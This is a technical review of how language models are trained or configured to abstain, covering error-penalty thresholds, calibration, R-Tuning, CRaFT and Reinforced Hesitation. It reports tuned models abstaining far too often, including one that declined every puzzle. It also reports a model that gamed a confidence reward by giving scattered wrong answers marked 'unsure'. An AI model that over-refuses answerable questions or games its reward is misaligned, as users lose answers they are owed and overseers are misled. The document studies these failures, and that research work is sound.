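# Fixed and adjustable thresholds for when a language model should answer or abstain

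## How the cost of a mistake determines when to answer

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It will usually give a fluent answer to a factual question whether or not it has the facts, and its wrong answers tend to read just like its right ones. One remedy is to let the model abstain, which means declining to answer because it may be wrong, most plainly by saying "I don't know." *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, uses the term more broadly to include refusals of harmful requests. Those refusals need a different kind of rule because they depend on the effects an answer might have, even if it is correct.

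The rule for abstention in the narrow sense is usually a threshold t, the lowest probability of being correct at which the model should answer. At t = 0.75, the model answers when it has at least a 75% chance of being right and otherwise says that it does not know.

A threshold can be built into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) did this by deducting points for wrong answers during training until the model learned to abstain when a guess would lose points on average. Changing a trained-in threshold requires retraining or replacing the model. A stated threshold is written in the prompt, the text sent with the question, so whoever writes the prompt can change it for each question. Some researchers propose including the whole scoring rule there. A stated threshold works only if the model follows it. An external threshold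 is a cutoff in separate software, which withholds the answer if a confidence score falls below it. Most of the confidence-estimation methods that Wen and colleagues survey produce scores for this kind of cutoff.

The threshold's location determines who can change it and how easily, but not what its value should be. A short derivation gives that value.

### From the price of an error to a threshold

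Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0. The quantity λ is the error penalty. Let q be the true chance that the model's answer to a given question is right. Answering then earns 1 with probability q and loses λ with probability 1 − q, which comes to q − λ(1 − q) on average. Abstaining brings exactly 0. So answering is the better choice when q − λ(1 − q) is above zero, and rearranging gives

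q > λ/(1 + λ).

With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. A threshold t implies a penalty of λ = t/(1 − t). Calculating this penalty is a useful check on thresholds chosen because they sound careful. Requiring 99% certainty means treating one wrong answer as canceling out 99 right ones, which may be appropriate for some questions. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, giving thresholds of 50% and just over 99%.

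Common ways of grading models implicitly set λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. Plain accuracy, the share of all questions that the model gets right, sets λ at 0, so abstaining can lower a model's score but never raise it. "Effective reliability", another measure in the survey by Wen and colleagues, subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and divides by the total number of questions. This sets λ at 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

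Unlike open questions, multiple-choice questions have a minimum probability for the most likely answer. With four options, that minimum is 25%, so a penalty below one third never makes abstaining worthwhile.

The rule is much older than language models. Its standard source is a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow of IBM, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, about machines that sort patterns into classes, such as printed characters into digits. The machine finds the most probable class and accepts it if its probability is high enough. Otherwise, it rejects the pattern and passes it on to be rescanned or checked by a person. No other rule rejects fewer patterns at the same error rate. Chow had already proved this in a 1957 paper on reading characters printed on cheques. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

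### When abstaining has a cost too

Scoring abstention at 0 is a convenience. Someone who asks a question and gets "I don't know" has lost time at least, and may have lost more. Let B be the benefit of a right answer, H the harm of a wrong one and A the cost of abstaining, all on one scale. Answering is worth qB − (1 − q)H on average and abstaining is worth −A, so the model should answer when

q > (H − A)/(B + H).

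Setting B = 1, H = λ and A = 0 gives the simpler rule. Chow's 1970 paper gives the same formula in different notation, with separate costs for an error, a rejection and a correct recognition. Hellman and Raviv's *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970), published a few months later, also bases the best cutoff on the relative costs of error and rejection. Only the proportions of B, H and A affect the cutoff, so multiplying all three by ten leaves it unchanged.

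Raising the abstention cost, A, can lower the threshold considerably. With B = 1 and H = 3, the threshold is 75% when A is 0, 62.5% when A is 0.5, and 50% when A is 1. When abstaining costs as much as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the model should always answer. A can also be negative, which raises the threshold, if abstaining is useful in itself, for example because "I don't know" sends the question to a human expert who will probably get it right.

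H can also vary between mistakes. Chow remarked in 1957 that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine, presumably because a stray asterisk in a sum of money is easy to notice. For a language model, H is then the average harm over the wrong answers it might give to a question, so the right choice between answering and abstaining can differ for two questions with the same q.

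### Ten questions

Suppose a model's chances of being right on ten questions are 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and it reports exactly these numbers as its confidence. If it answers every question, it can expect 6.2 right answers (the sum of the ten numbers) and 3.8 wrong ones. With a threshold of t = 0.75, it answers only the first four and can expect 3.5 right answers and 0.5 wrong ones.

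Which policy scores better depends on λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. At λ = 3, answering everything scores 6.2 − 3 × 3.8 = −5.2, while answering four questions scores 3.5 − 3 × 0.5 = +2.0. At λ = 0, the scores are 6.2 and 3.5. In both cases, the cautious policy loses 2.7 right answers and avoids 3.3 wrong ones. This trade raises the score at λ = 3, but at λ = 0 the lost answers are over-abstention. The model declined questions that were worth answering and that it would have answered correctly. Wen and colleagues list an over-abstention score that counts abstentions on questions that human labels mark as ones to answer. This score has no penalty term, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

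In this example, the model's expected accuracy on the four questions it answers is 3.5/4, or 87.5%, because all four meet the 75% threshold and three exceed it by a wide margin. A 75% threshold is commonly misread as accepting a 25% error rate, but it only sets the minimum confidence the model needs to answer a question. Chow proved that if the probabilities are exact, the error rate among accepted cases can never exceed 1 − t. In practice, it is usually well below that limit.

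Chow also showed that the threshold measures how many right answers are lost for each wrong answer avoided when the model abstains slightly more often. Near t = 0.75, abstaining on four more borderline questions removes about one wrong answer and three right ones. At λ = 3, one wrong answer counts as much as three right ones, so the loss and the gain balance at 0.75, and the threshold should be set there.

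### Coverage and the risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold raises coverage, and it normally raises risk too, because the model is less sure of the added answers. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. Here are some points on the curve for the ten questions, starting with the most confident answers.

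| Questions answered | Coverage | Expected right | Expected wrong | Wrong among answered | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 40% | 3.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 50% | 4.2 | 0.8 | 16% | 1.8 |
| 7 | 70% | 5.3 | 1.7 | 24.3% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 100% | 6.2 | 3.8 | 38% | −5.2 |

An operator who actually wanted at most 25% errors could let the model answer seven questions, including one it has only a 50% chance of getting right. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, answering seven scores 0.2, which is barely better than answering none, while answering four scores 2.0.

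People often specify an error rate anyway. One reason to do so, which Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) point out in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, is that the cost of an error and the cost of a rejection may come in different units, with no obvious way to convert one into the other. Someone without a conversion can set a maximum error rate and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize errors. Franc and colleagues prove that both methods lead to the same kind of policy as setting an explicit cost, in which the model ranks cases by risk, accepts those below a cutoff and rejects those above it. Cases exactly at the cutoff may have to be decided at random. For example, to cover 45% of the ten questions, the model would answer four and toss a coin to decide whether to answer the fifth. The three methods therefore differ only in which point on the curve they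 select, and choosing an error rate or a coverage still implies an unstated cost for mistakes.

Researchers often summarize the curve with a single number, the area under it, where lower is better. For the ten questions, the average risk over the ten possible coverage levels is about 19.5%. The area is useful for comparing scoring methods, but it gives weight to coverage levels that a particular operator would never use.

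### Calibration and ranking

The discussion so far assumes that q, the model's probability of being correct, is known exactly. Real systems have only a reported confidence, c, which estimates q. This estimate can be wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse.

A model is well calibrated if its reported confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right. Ranking is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than random ordering.

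A model can be well calibrated without ranking its answers well, or the reverse. Suppose it reports 62% confidence on each of the ten questions. On average 6.2 of the ten answers are right, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which questions to answer. With a cutoff of 75% it answers none of them, with a cutoff of 60% it answers all of them, and the risk is 38% at any coverage. Suppose instead that it reports 99.5% on the first question, 99% on the second, and so on down to 92% on the last, in the same order as the true chances. The ranking and the risk-coverage curve are as good as if it had reported the true chances, but the numbers are far too high. With a cutoff of 75% the model answers all ten questions and scores −5.2 at λ = 3. A cutoff of 97.5% would select the right four, but that cutoff can't be worked out from λ alone.

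Bad calibration is therefore the easier fault to fix from outside the model. Franc and colleagues show that a score that only ranks cases by risk is enough to build the best policy, once the right cutoff is found. Finding it requires a calibration set, meaning questions with known answers that were not used in training. Dietterich (2021) describes two methods: correct the probabilities and then apply Chow's rule, or leave the scores alone and take the lowest cutoff at which the answered cases reach the desired accuracy, which can come with a statistical guarantee. The second method targets average accuracy over the questions it answers, so with a 75% target it would answer seven of the ten questions, while Chow's rule at λ = 3 answers four.

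When a system's probabilities are too high for one class and too low for another, any single cutoff will accept cases of the first class that it should reject, or reject cases of the second that it should accept. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) address this problem by giving each class its own cutoff. They tested the method on satellite-style images of farmland in England, using two classifiers to distinguish five kinds of ground cover. Accuracy on the accepted pixels was higher than with a single cutoff at the rejection rates they tried, up to 20%. The size of the gain is doubtful, because they chose the cutoffs on the same test pixels that they used for the comparison, and five adjustable cutoffs will fit such data better than one even by luck. Still, a language model that is overconfident about case law and underconfident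 about arithmetic would have the same problem with a single cutoff.

How precisely a model needs to estimate its probability of being correct depends on whether the threshold might change. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80% threshold, where the decision is the same whether the probability is 88% or 96%. A model trained with a fixed threshold only needs to determine whether the probability is above or below it. If the penalty for a mistake later rises from 4 to 9, the threshold rises to 90%, and the model has to distinguish an 88% answer from a 96% one.

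## R-Tuning: teaching refusal from questions the model got wrong

The most direct way to build a threshold into a model's weights is supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on example questions paired with the replies the model should give. Teaching abstention means making some of those replies a form of "I don't know" and choosing which questions get them. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) chose the questions the model had answered incorrectly. They attributed many invented facts to ordinary fine-tuning, because it trains the model to answer every question, including those about facts it didn't learn in its original training.

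R-Tuning is short for refusal-aware instruction tuning, where "refusal" means abstention. The model answers every question in a training set once, and a program checks the answers and sorts the questions by whether the model got them right. The researchers then write new training replies, confident for the questions it got right and uncertain for those it got wrong, and fine-tune the original model on both. The labels depend on which questions that model answered correctly, so they can differ between models, and nobody has to judge how obscure a question is.

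### Three variants

The main variant, called padding, keeps the correct answer in every training reply and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. The tuned model therefore always gives an answer, and a reader or a program can treat "I am unsure" as an abstention by discarding the answer before it. A second variant, R-Tuning-R, replaces the answer to each failed question with a phrase such as "It is impossible to know", so the model itself declines. The third, R-Tuning-U, samples ten answers to each question, measures how much they vary, and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure", without checking whether any answer is correct.

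Models trained with R-Tuning refuse most often when a question has no right answer, such as why mice can catch cats or how long an invented animal lives. With padding, models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters declined between 87% and 99% of these questions, depending on the model and the test. With R-Tuning-R, they declined 98% or more. The untuned models declined 2% to 28%, although the prompt allowed them to decline. Zhang and colleagues name R-Tuning-R in the caption to their main refusal results, but the figures there are the ones their appendix lists for padding. A model that declined every question would score 100% on these tests, so they cannot detect over-abstention.

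Results on answerable questions are more informative. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model tuned with R-Tuning-R answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right. The same model after ordinary fine-tuning answered everything and got 66.5% right. Per 100 questions, R-Tuning-R gave up about 28 right answers and avoided about 28 wrong ones, so it was the better choice only if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right one does good. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the smallest model answered 6% of the questions and got 22% of those right, slightly worse than guessing among four options.

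### The threshold in the labels

R-Tuning with padding sets no explicit threshold, but its training implies one. Fine-tuning pushes the model's probability of outputting "sure" toward the share of "sure" labels among questions the model doesn't distinguish, which is how often it got those questions right. If the model then outputs whichever word is more likely, it outputs "sure" when its chance of being right is above one half. This amounts to t = 0.5, or an error penalty of 1. The mix of training examples can change the threshold. If each failed question appeared twice in the training set, the threshold would rise to two thirds, which corresponds to a penalty of 2.

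This training fixes the word "sure", but the model still assigns it a probability. Zhang and colleagues combine that probability with the probability of the answer to rank answers by confidence. An operator with access to these probabilities could apply an external threshold to them.

One answer per question is also a crude measurement, because a model with a 60% chance of being right will still be labeled wrong four times in ten. Later methods sample several answers and set an explicit cutoff on the share that are correct. If the model gets a question right in six of ten samples, the question counts as known with a cutoff of 0.5, and the training reply is a correct answer, but with a cutoff of 0.7 it counts as unknown, and the training reply is "I don't know". Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the implied error penalty from 1 to about 2.3.

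A developer who wants the stricter rule can reuse the samples, but must relabel every question with five or six right answers and train the model again. Changing the penalty also requires retraining when it is applied through reinforcement learning, as in the work of Mohamadi and colleagues. Ten samples also give a noisy estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly. If the true chance is exactly 60%, the model still gets at least seven answers right about 38% of the time, and the question then counts as known under the stricter cutoff.

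In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) used ten samples and a cutoff of 0.1, so one right answer in ten was enough. Taken as a threshold, this cutoff implies that nine wrong answers cancel one right answer. They tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The tuned model abstained on 48% of the questions that neither it nor the original model answered correctly, and on 10% of the questions that the original had answered correctly.

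Another version by Yang and colleagues has no cutoff. It turns every sample into a training example, so a question with nine right answers and one wrong one appears nine times with an answer and once with an abstention. Here too, the most likely reply should switch to abstention when roughly half the samples are wrong. This would explain why the model was more cautious, with abstention rising to 68% on questions it would have missed and 16% on questions it would have got right. Raising the cutoff in the first version also increased abstention on both kinds of question.

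At the other extreme, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, counted a question as known only if all ten samples were right. A true 100% threshold would imply an infinite penalty for wrong answers, but ten samples are too few to enforce one, since a question with a 93% chance of a right answer still passes about half the time. Both groups worked with Llama 2 chat models and TriviaQA, and neither derived its cutoff from a penalty for wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues say they chose theirs for simplicity.

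They also found a way to avoid some retraining. They labeled the training set ten times, with cutoffs from 0.1 to 1.0, and put a number before each question to indicate the cutoff used to label it. A single model trained on all ten versions could then switch cutoffs when the number in the prompt changed. At the strictest setting, it gave 27% right answers and 49% correct abstentions, close to the 29% and 46% of a model trained for that cutoff alone. The developer still has to choose the available cutoffs before training, and ten samples allow only steps of 0.1.

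### Why the tuned models abstained too often

The model that Cheng and colleagues trained for the strictest cutoff answered only 35% of the test questions and got 83% of those right. Before tuning, 45% of all test questions had passed the ten-out-of-ten test. The tuned model declined more than two fifths of these, which even a very strict threshold cannot justify. A second stage of training, which rewarded the preferred reply over the alternative, led the model to answer many of them again. One such method raised correct answers from 29% to 39% of all questions but lowered correct abstentions from 46% to 39%.

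Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, looked for the causes of this over-abstention. They describe the same experiment as a fall in accuracy from 45% to 29%, but these figures use different measures, as 45% is the share of questions the model answered correctly in all ten samples. In their own tests, the same Llama 2 model answered 54% of the TriviaQA questions correctly before any tuning.

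The first cause they propose is what they call a static conflict, in which two similar questions get opposite labels. They compared the model's internal representations of the training questions and found that many "I don't know" questions were close to questions the model was supposed to answer. A slight difference between two questions can change the model's answer from right to wrong, so labels based on correctness can differ even when the representations are almost the same. Training then teaches the model both to answer and to abstain on similar representations, and it starts abstaining on questions it could have answered.

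A dynamic conflict arises because the labels describe the model before fine-tuning, while fine-tuning changes what it can answer. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly and then tested it again. On MMLU, performance improved on 69% of the questions where the model had initially given the right option a probability below one half. Any rise in that probability counted as an improvement, even if the right option remained unlikely. On TriviaQA, the share that improved was 12% after a similar amount of training and 23% after the longest run.

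Their remedy, CRaFT, drops questions that the model got wrong but improved on during the trial training. From the rest, it keeps the wrong answers the model was least certain of as examples of abstention, and the right answers it was most certain of as examples of answering. The results for Llama 3 8B, as shares of all questions, were as follows.

| Training | MMLU right | MMLU wrong | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong |
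|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 33.1% | 66.8% | 33.2% |
| Labels from correctness alone | 63.9% | 21.6% | 45.4% | 13.2% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 43.5% | 10.9% |

CRaFT was meant to reduce over-abstention, yet coverage on MMLU fell from 85.5% with the ordinary labels to 62.9% with CRaFT. Per 100 questions, CRaFT avoided 12 wrong answers and lost 10.6 right ones, so it is the better model at any error penalty above about 0.9. It would still be the worse choice for an operator whose users complain about too many abstentions.

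Zhu and colleagues judge the methods by their own score, which also penalizes errors. It simplifies to the share of right answers minus λ times the share of wrong ones, where λ is the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers. For Llama 3, that ratio is about 2 on MMLU and about 0.7 on Natural Questions, a harder set drawn from Google searches. The penalty for a wrong answer therefore depends on how accurate the original model was, which has little to do with how much the error harms the person who asked.

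Labels can also go out of date when the model is used in a different setting. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied models that receive retrieved documents with each question. When all the documents were irrelevant, the models often declined questions they could answer without any documents. R-Tuning made this over-refusal worse. Fine-tuning on examples with both useful and irrelevant documents reduced it, using labels that accounted for whether the answer was in the documents or in the model's own knowledge.

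### Rewarding confidence that matches agreement

Each of these labels applies to a whole question. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, judge each sampled reply separately. They use reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce replies that score higher. For each question, the model writes ten replies, each with an answer and the word "sure" or "unsure". A second, smaller model groups the answers by meaning. If six replies name Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne, the Canberra replies earn the confidence reward for "sure" and the other four earn it for "unsure".

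The method needs a separate reward for correct answers. When An and Xu removed it, the model learned to get the confidence reward by giving scattered wrong answers marked "unsure", and it abstained on almost everything.

They trained Llama 3 8B on ParaRel and compared it with R-Tuning on a score from 0 to 100 that combines keeping right answers with abstaining on questions the original model got wrong. R-Tuning scored higher on ParaRel itself, 79.0 to 74.3. On TriviaQA, which neither model had trained on, R-Tuning fell to 49.5 and the new method scored 70.8. R-Tuning was far too cautious there, answering only 26% of all questions correctly, compared with 68% for the original model and 62% for the new method. Much of the improvement seems to come from reinforcement learning itself, since a version with one verdict per question scored 65.0 on TriviaQA. The reward for individual replies added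 about six points on TriviaQA and about twelve on Natural Questions.

The threshold is still fixed. An and Xu set it at half the samples, five out of ten, in all their experiments, and changing it would require another training run. The threshold also applies to agreement, which is only a stand-in for the chance of being right. If six replies had wrongly named Sydney, they would still have earned the confidence reward for saying "sure" and missed only the reward for a correct answer.

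*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses labels that don't depend on a cutoff. The model learns to state its confidence before it answers, and the target for that confidence is the share of its sampled answers that are right. The question with six right answers out of ten gets a target of 0.6. An operator can later move the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 without relabeling the data or retraining the model.

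## Reinforced Hesitation: one trained model for each price of error

In R-Tuning and its successors, the penalty for a mistake is implicit in how researchers label the training questions. Reinforced Hesitation, proposed by Mohamadi and colleagues, puts the penalty directly into the training reward. It modifies reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a common way to train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. The model attempts each problem several times (eight in these experiments), and a program scores the attempts. Training then makes attempts scoring above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Normally a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so "I don't know" never earns more than a wrong guess.

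Mohamadi and colleagues deduct λ points for a wrong answer and leave abstention at 0. Suppose four of the eight attempts are right, three are wrong and one abstains. Under the usual reward the average is 0.5, so the abstention scores below average and becomes less likely. With λ = 2 the average is (4 − 6)/8 = −0.25, so the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. Abstention becomes more likely exactly when the share of right answers among those given is below λ/(1 + λ). Here that share is 4/7, or 57%, and the threshold is 67%.

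Nobody has to decide in advance which questions the model knows. The attempts come from the current model, so the training signal doesn't go out of date as fixed labels do. Mohamadi and colleagues train a separate model for each λ and call each one a specialist.

### Logic puzzles

They first trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles. Each puzzle has five to seven characters who either always tell the truth or always lie, and the solver must work out from their statements which are which. About a third of the puzzles contain complicated nested statements and count as hard. They trained six specialists, one each with λ at 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20.

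The λ = 0 model got about 84% of the puzzles right and nearly all the rest wrong. The λ = 1 model got 77.5% right, abstained on 19.5%, and got 3% wrong. The λ = 10 model abstained on about 40% of the puzzles, including nearly all the hard ones, and more than 99% of its answers were right.

Mohamadi and colleagues scored each specialist at all six penalties to see whether one model was best at all of them. The λ = 0 model did best when errors carried no penalty, with 0.837 points per puzzle, but fell to −2.36 at a penalty of 20. The λ = 5 model fell only from 0.659 to 0.547 over the same range, because it was wrong on fewer than 1% of puzzles. Based on these scores, the two models would score equally at a penalty of about 1.2. The best models for each penalty were generally those trained at or near it.

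Some of the abstentions were due to the experiment's rules on response length. Responses could be at most 4,096 tokens (word fragments) long, and a response that ran over lost 1.5λ. The prompt also told the model to abstain if it couldn't finish within the limit. The researchers read 44 abstentions and found that 59% of the explanations were about time or effort, while 23% were about the puzzle being too hard. On one puzzle that the λ = 0 model solved in every attempt, the λ = 10 model abstained 72% of the time. With a higher token limit, the same penalty might have produced fewer abstentions.

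The λ = 20 model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. This was a training failure, because constant abstention earns 0 points, while the λ = 10 model still earned 0.559 points per puzzle when scored with a penalty of 20. The λ = 10 run nearly ended the same way. About a quarter of the way through training, the model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles, but that rate later fell to about 10%.

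Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation. If answering everything loses points on average, the quickest way to improve is to answer less often, on easy questions as well as hard ones. Once the model abstains in nearly every attempt, all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, 0, so training has nothing to reinforce. They reproduced the collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of questions it answered well and questions it answered badly. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering the questions it was good at fell from 1 to below 0.01, although it still got 94% to 97% of them right when forced to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the questions it answered badly, the collapse didn't happen. A larger model also collapsed, and recovered only after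 more than 6,000 steps.

So a very high penalty can fail even where a very strict threshold is appropriate. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained specialists on medical exam questions, and the one trained at λ = 10 also abstained on almost all of them. There, though, no specialist's answers were accurate enough to meet the 91% threshold.

### Competition mathematics

The next experiment used Qwen3.5-4B and the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Mohamadi and colleagues trained five specialists and tested them on 2,538 problems.

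| λ in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Per 100 problems, going from λ = 0 to λ = 1 avoids about five wrong answers and loses only one right one. Going from λ = 5 to λ = 10 avoids 2.5 wrong answers and loses 19 right ones, which is worthwhile only if avoiding one wrong answer matters more than keeping about 7.6 right ones. The true error rates are somewhat lower at every λ, because between 10% and 21% of the answers counted as wrong differed from the reference answer only in notation.

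Mohamadi and colleagues scored every specialist at all five penalties. The matching specialist scored highest at penalties of 0, 1 and 10. At a penalty of 2, the λ = 1 model beat it by 0.753 to 0.749, and at a penalty of 5, the λ = 2 model beat it by 0.571 to 0.561. Gaps this small could easily come from chance differences between training runs. The comparison also slightly favors the matching specialist, because the researchers kept the version of each model that scored best at its own penalty on these same problems. The evidence for specialization on MATH therefore comes mostly from the λ = 10 model, which scored 0.392 at its own penalty, compared with 0.282 for the next best model.

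That model also abstained on many problems it could have solved. It abstained in at least half of its attempts on 878 problems, which the λ = 0 model got right 75% of the time. Answering all of them would still have lost about 1.7 points per problem at λ = 10. But 75% is an average, and the model should have answered any individual problem where the chance of being right was above 91%. The λ = 1 model chose its abstentions more precisely. It abstained most of the time on 154 problems, and the λ = 0 model got only 34% of those right.

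### TruthRL: a single penalty of 1

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of reward with one fixed penalty, λ = 1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents. Compared with prompting alone, this training cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised right ones from 48.8% to 56.6%. Another version, trained with the same penalty for abstaining as for a wrong answer, got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong. Allowing abstention therefore lost about four right answers per 100 questions and avoided 20 wrong ones. The model also was not overly cautious on a different task. It abstained on 2.7% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 91% for a model trained with their version of R-Tuning.

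A developer can also move the threshold by changing the reward for abstention, as *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) does. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, an abstention reward of −0.5 gives a threshold of 25%, and a reward of +0.5 gives 75%. Wei and colleagues trained both versions, and abstention on CRAG was 15% with the −0.5 reward, 24% with the neutral reward and 34% with the +0.5 reward. They preferred the neutral reward because it gave the highest score for right answers minus wrong ones. But that score uses λ = 1, so it should favor a model trained for λ = 1. By their figures, the +0.5 version would score best if each wrong answer subtracted 3 points.

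### Specialists against a confidence cutoff

There is little reason to train a separate specialist for each penalty unless it beats a single model with an adjustable external threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this on MATH by comparing the specialists with RLCR, which trains one model to output a confidence with each answer. For each penalty λ, they discarded RLCR's answers with a confidence below λ/(1 + λ) and compared its score with that of the specialist trained with that penalty.

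At λ = 0, RLCR led by 0.3 points per 100 problems. The specialists led by 1.5 points at λ = 1, by about 4 at λ = 2 and λ = 5, and by 18.6 at λ = 10. At that highest penalty, both methods gave wrong answers to just under 3% of the problems, but the specialist got 63% right and RLCR got 43%.

This is strong evidence that training a model for a single error penalty can help when that penalty is high, but part of the specialist's lead comes from the cutoff applied to RLCR. A cutoff of 0.91 is right for λ = 10 only if RLCR's stated confidence is well calibrated. With the looser cutoff of 0.83 that the researchers used for λ = 5, RLCR got 80.9% right and 5.8% wrong. Those results reduce the specialist's lead at λ = 10 to about 12 points. Choosing the cutoff on a calibration set would probably have shown that the looser one scores better.

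The model's coverage on MATH fell from 87% to 45% between two neighboring cutoffs, possibly because it stated its confidence on a coarse scale. In a separate experiment, He, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that their RLCR model reported confidence only in steps of 0.1. If the model on MATH did the same, a cutoff of 0.91 accepted only answers with a stated confidence of 100%.

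*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared TruthRL with an external threshold on the original model, set so that both answered the same share of questions. The best confidence score for the threshold measured how much the meaning of repeated answers varied. With this score, the original model had got 84.6% of the withheld questions wrong. TruthRL chose its abstentions about as well, at 84.3%. Its remaining advantage came from better answers, with a net gain of about five right answers per 100 questions answered.

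They then trained models for accuracy alone and added an external threshold, using a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. At the same coverage, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it won 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage is small, but the threshold stays adjustable. The result doesn't establish which approach is better for heavily penalized errors, because TruthRL's penalty is 1 and the specialists' large lead over RLCR appeared only at a penalty of 10.

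### One model told the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to replace the five MATH specialists with one model that reads λ in its prompt. Stating a penalty had little effect on most of the untuned frontier models they tested, so they trained a model to respond to it, varying λ among 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and putting the scoring rule before each problem. The trained model's abstention rate changed with λ, but covered only about 24% of the specialists' range.

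A model that ignores the penalty stated in the prompt can still do fairly well in this kind of training, because its average reward is the same as if λ were always 3.6, the mean of the five values. When the researchers trained a model with λ fixed at 3.6, it behaved much like the one that was told the penalty. They suspect that training settles on this simple policy before it finds the more complicated one that adjusts to the penalty. He and colleagues later succeeded with one adjustable model of about the same size, which also suggests that the obstacle was the training method rather than the size of the model.

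### Cascading through the specialists

A combination of fixed models can be somewhat adjustable. In a cascade, software gives the problem to the strictest model first. If that model abstains, the software tries the next strictest, and it returns the first answer it gets. An operator can make the system stricter by ending the sequence earlier. Mohamadi and colleagues report these results on MATH for sequences that start at λ = 10. The last column is calculated from the differences between rows.

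| Last model in the sequence | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average queries | Accuracy of the answers it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 1.00 | 96% |
| λ = 5 | 82.6% | 5.4% | 12.0% | 1.34 | 88% |
| λ = 2 | 86.7% | 6.2% | 7.1% | 1.46 | 83% |
| λ = 1 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 1.53 | 75% |
| λ = 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.58 | 32% |

The next model is worth including only if the fraction of its added answers that are right exceeds the threshold t. With t = 0.8, the sequence should end at the λ = 2 model, and with t = 0.9, it should contain only the λ = 10 model. The λ = 0 model answers nearly every question the others decline and gets about a third of them right, so it belongs in the sequence only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the reward for a right one.

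The cascade barely improves on the scores of the λ = 2 specialist it ends with, which gets 85.8% right and 6.1% wrong on its own. The operator gains a choice of five settings and a rough grade of confidence for each answer, but has to run several models.

The full cascade also gets more answers right with few queries. It reaches 90.0% accuracy with an average of 1.58 queries, while taking the most common of 16 answers from the λ = 0 model reaches 91.1%. On the logic puzzles, the full cascade gets 88.1% right and 11.5% wrong with an average of 2.2 queries.

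Asking the same specialist again also works, because its replies vary between attempts. When Mohamadi and colleagues let the λ = 1 puzzle model try up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer, right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, wrong ones rose from 3% to 7%, and abstentions almost disappeared. The gains on MATH were smaller. A user without access to the weights can therefore loosen a trained-in threshold by resubmitting a question after an "I don't know".

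## Telling an existing model the threshold in its prompt

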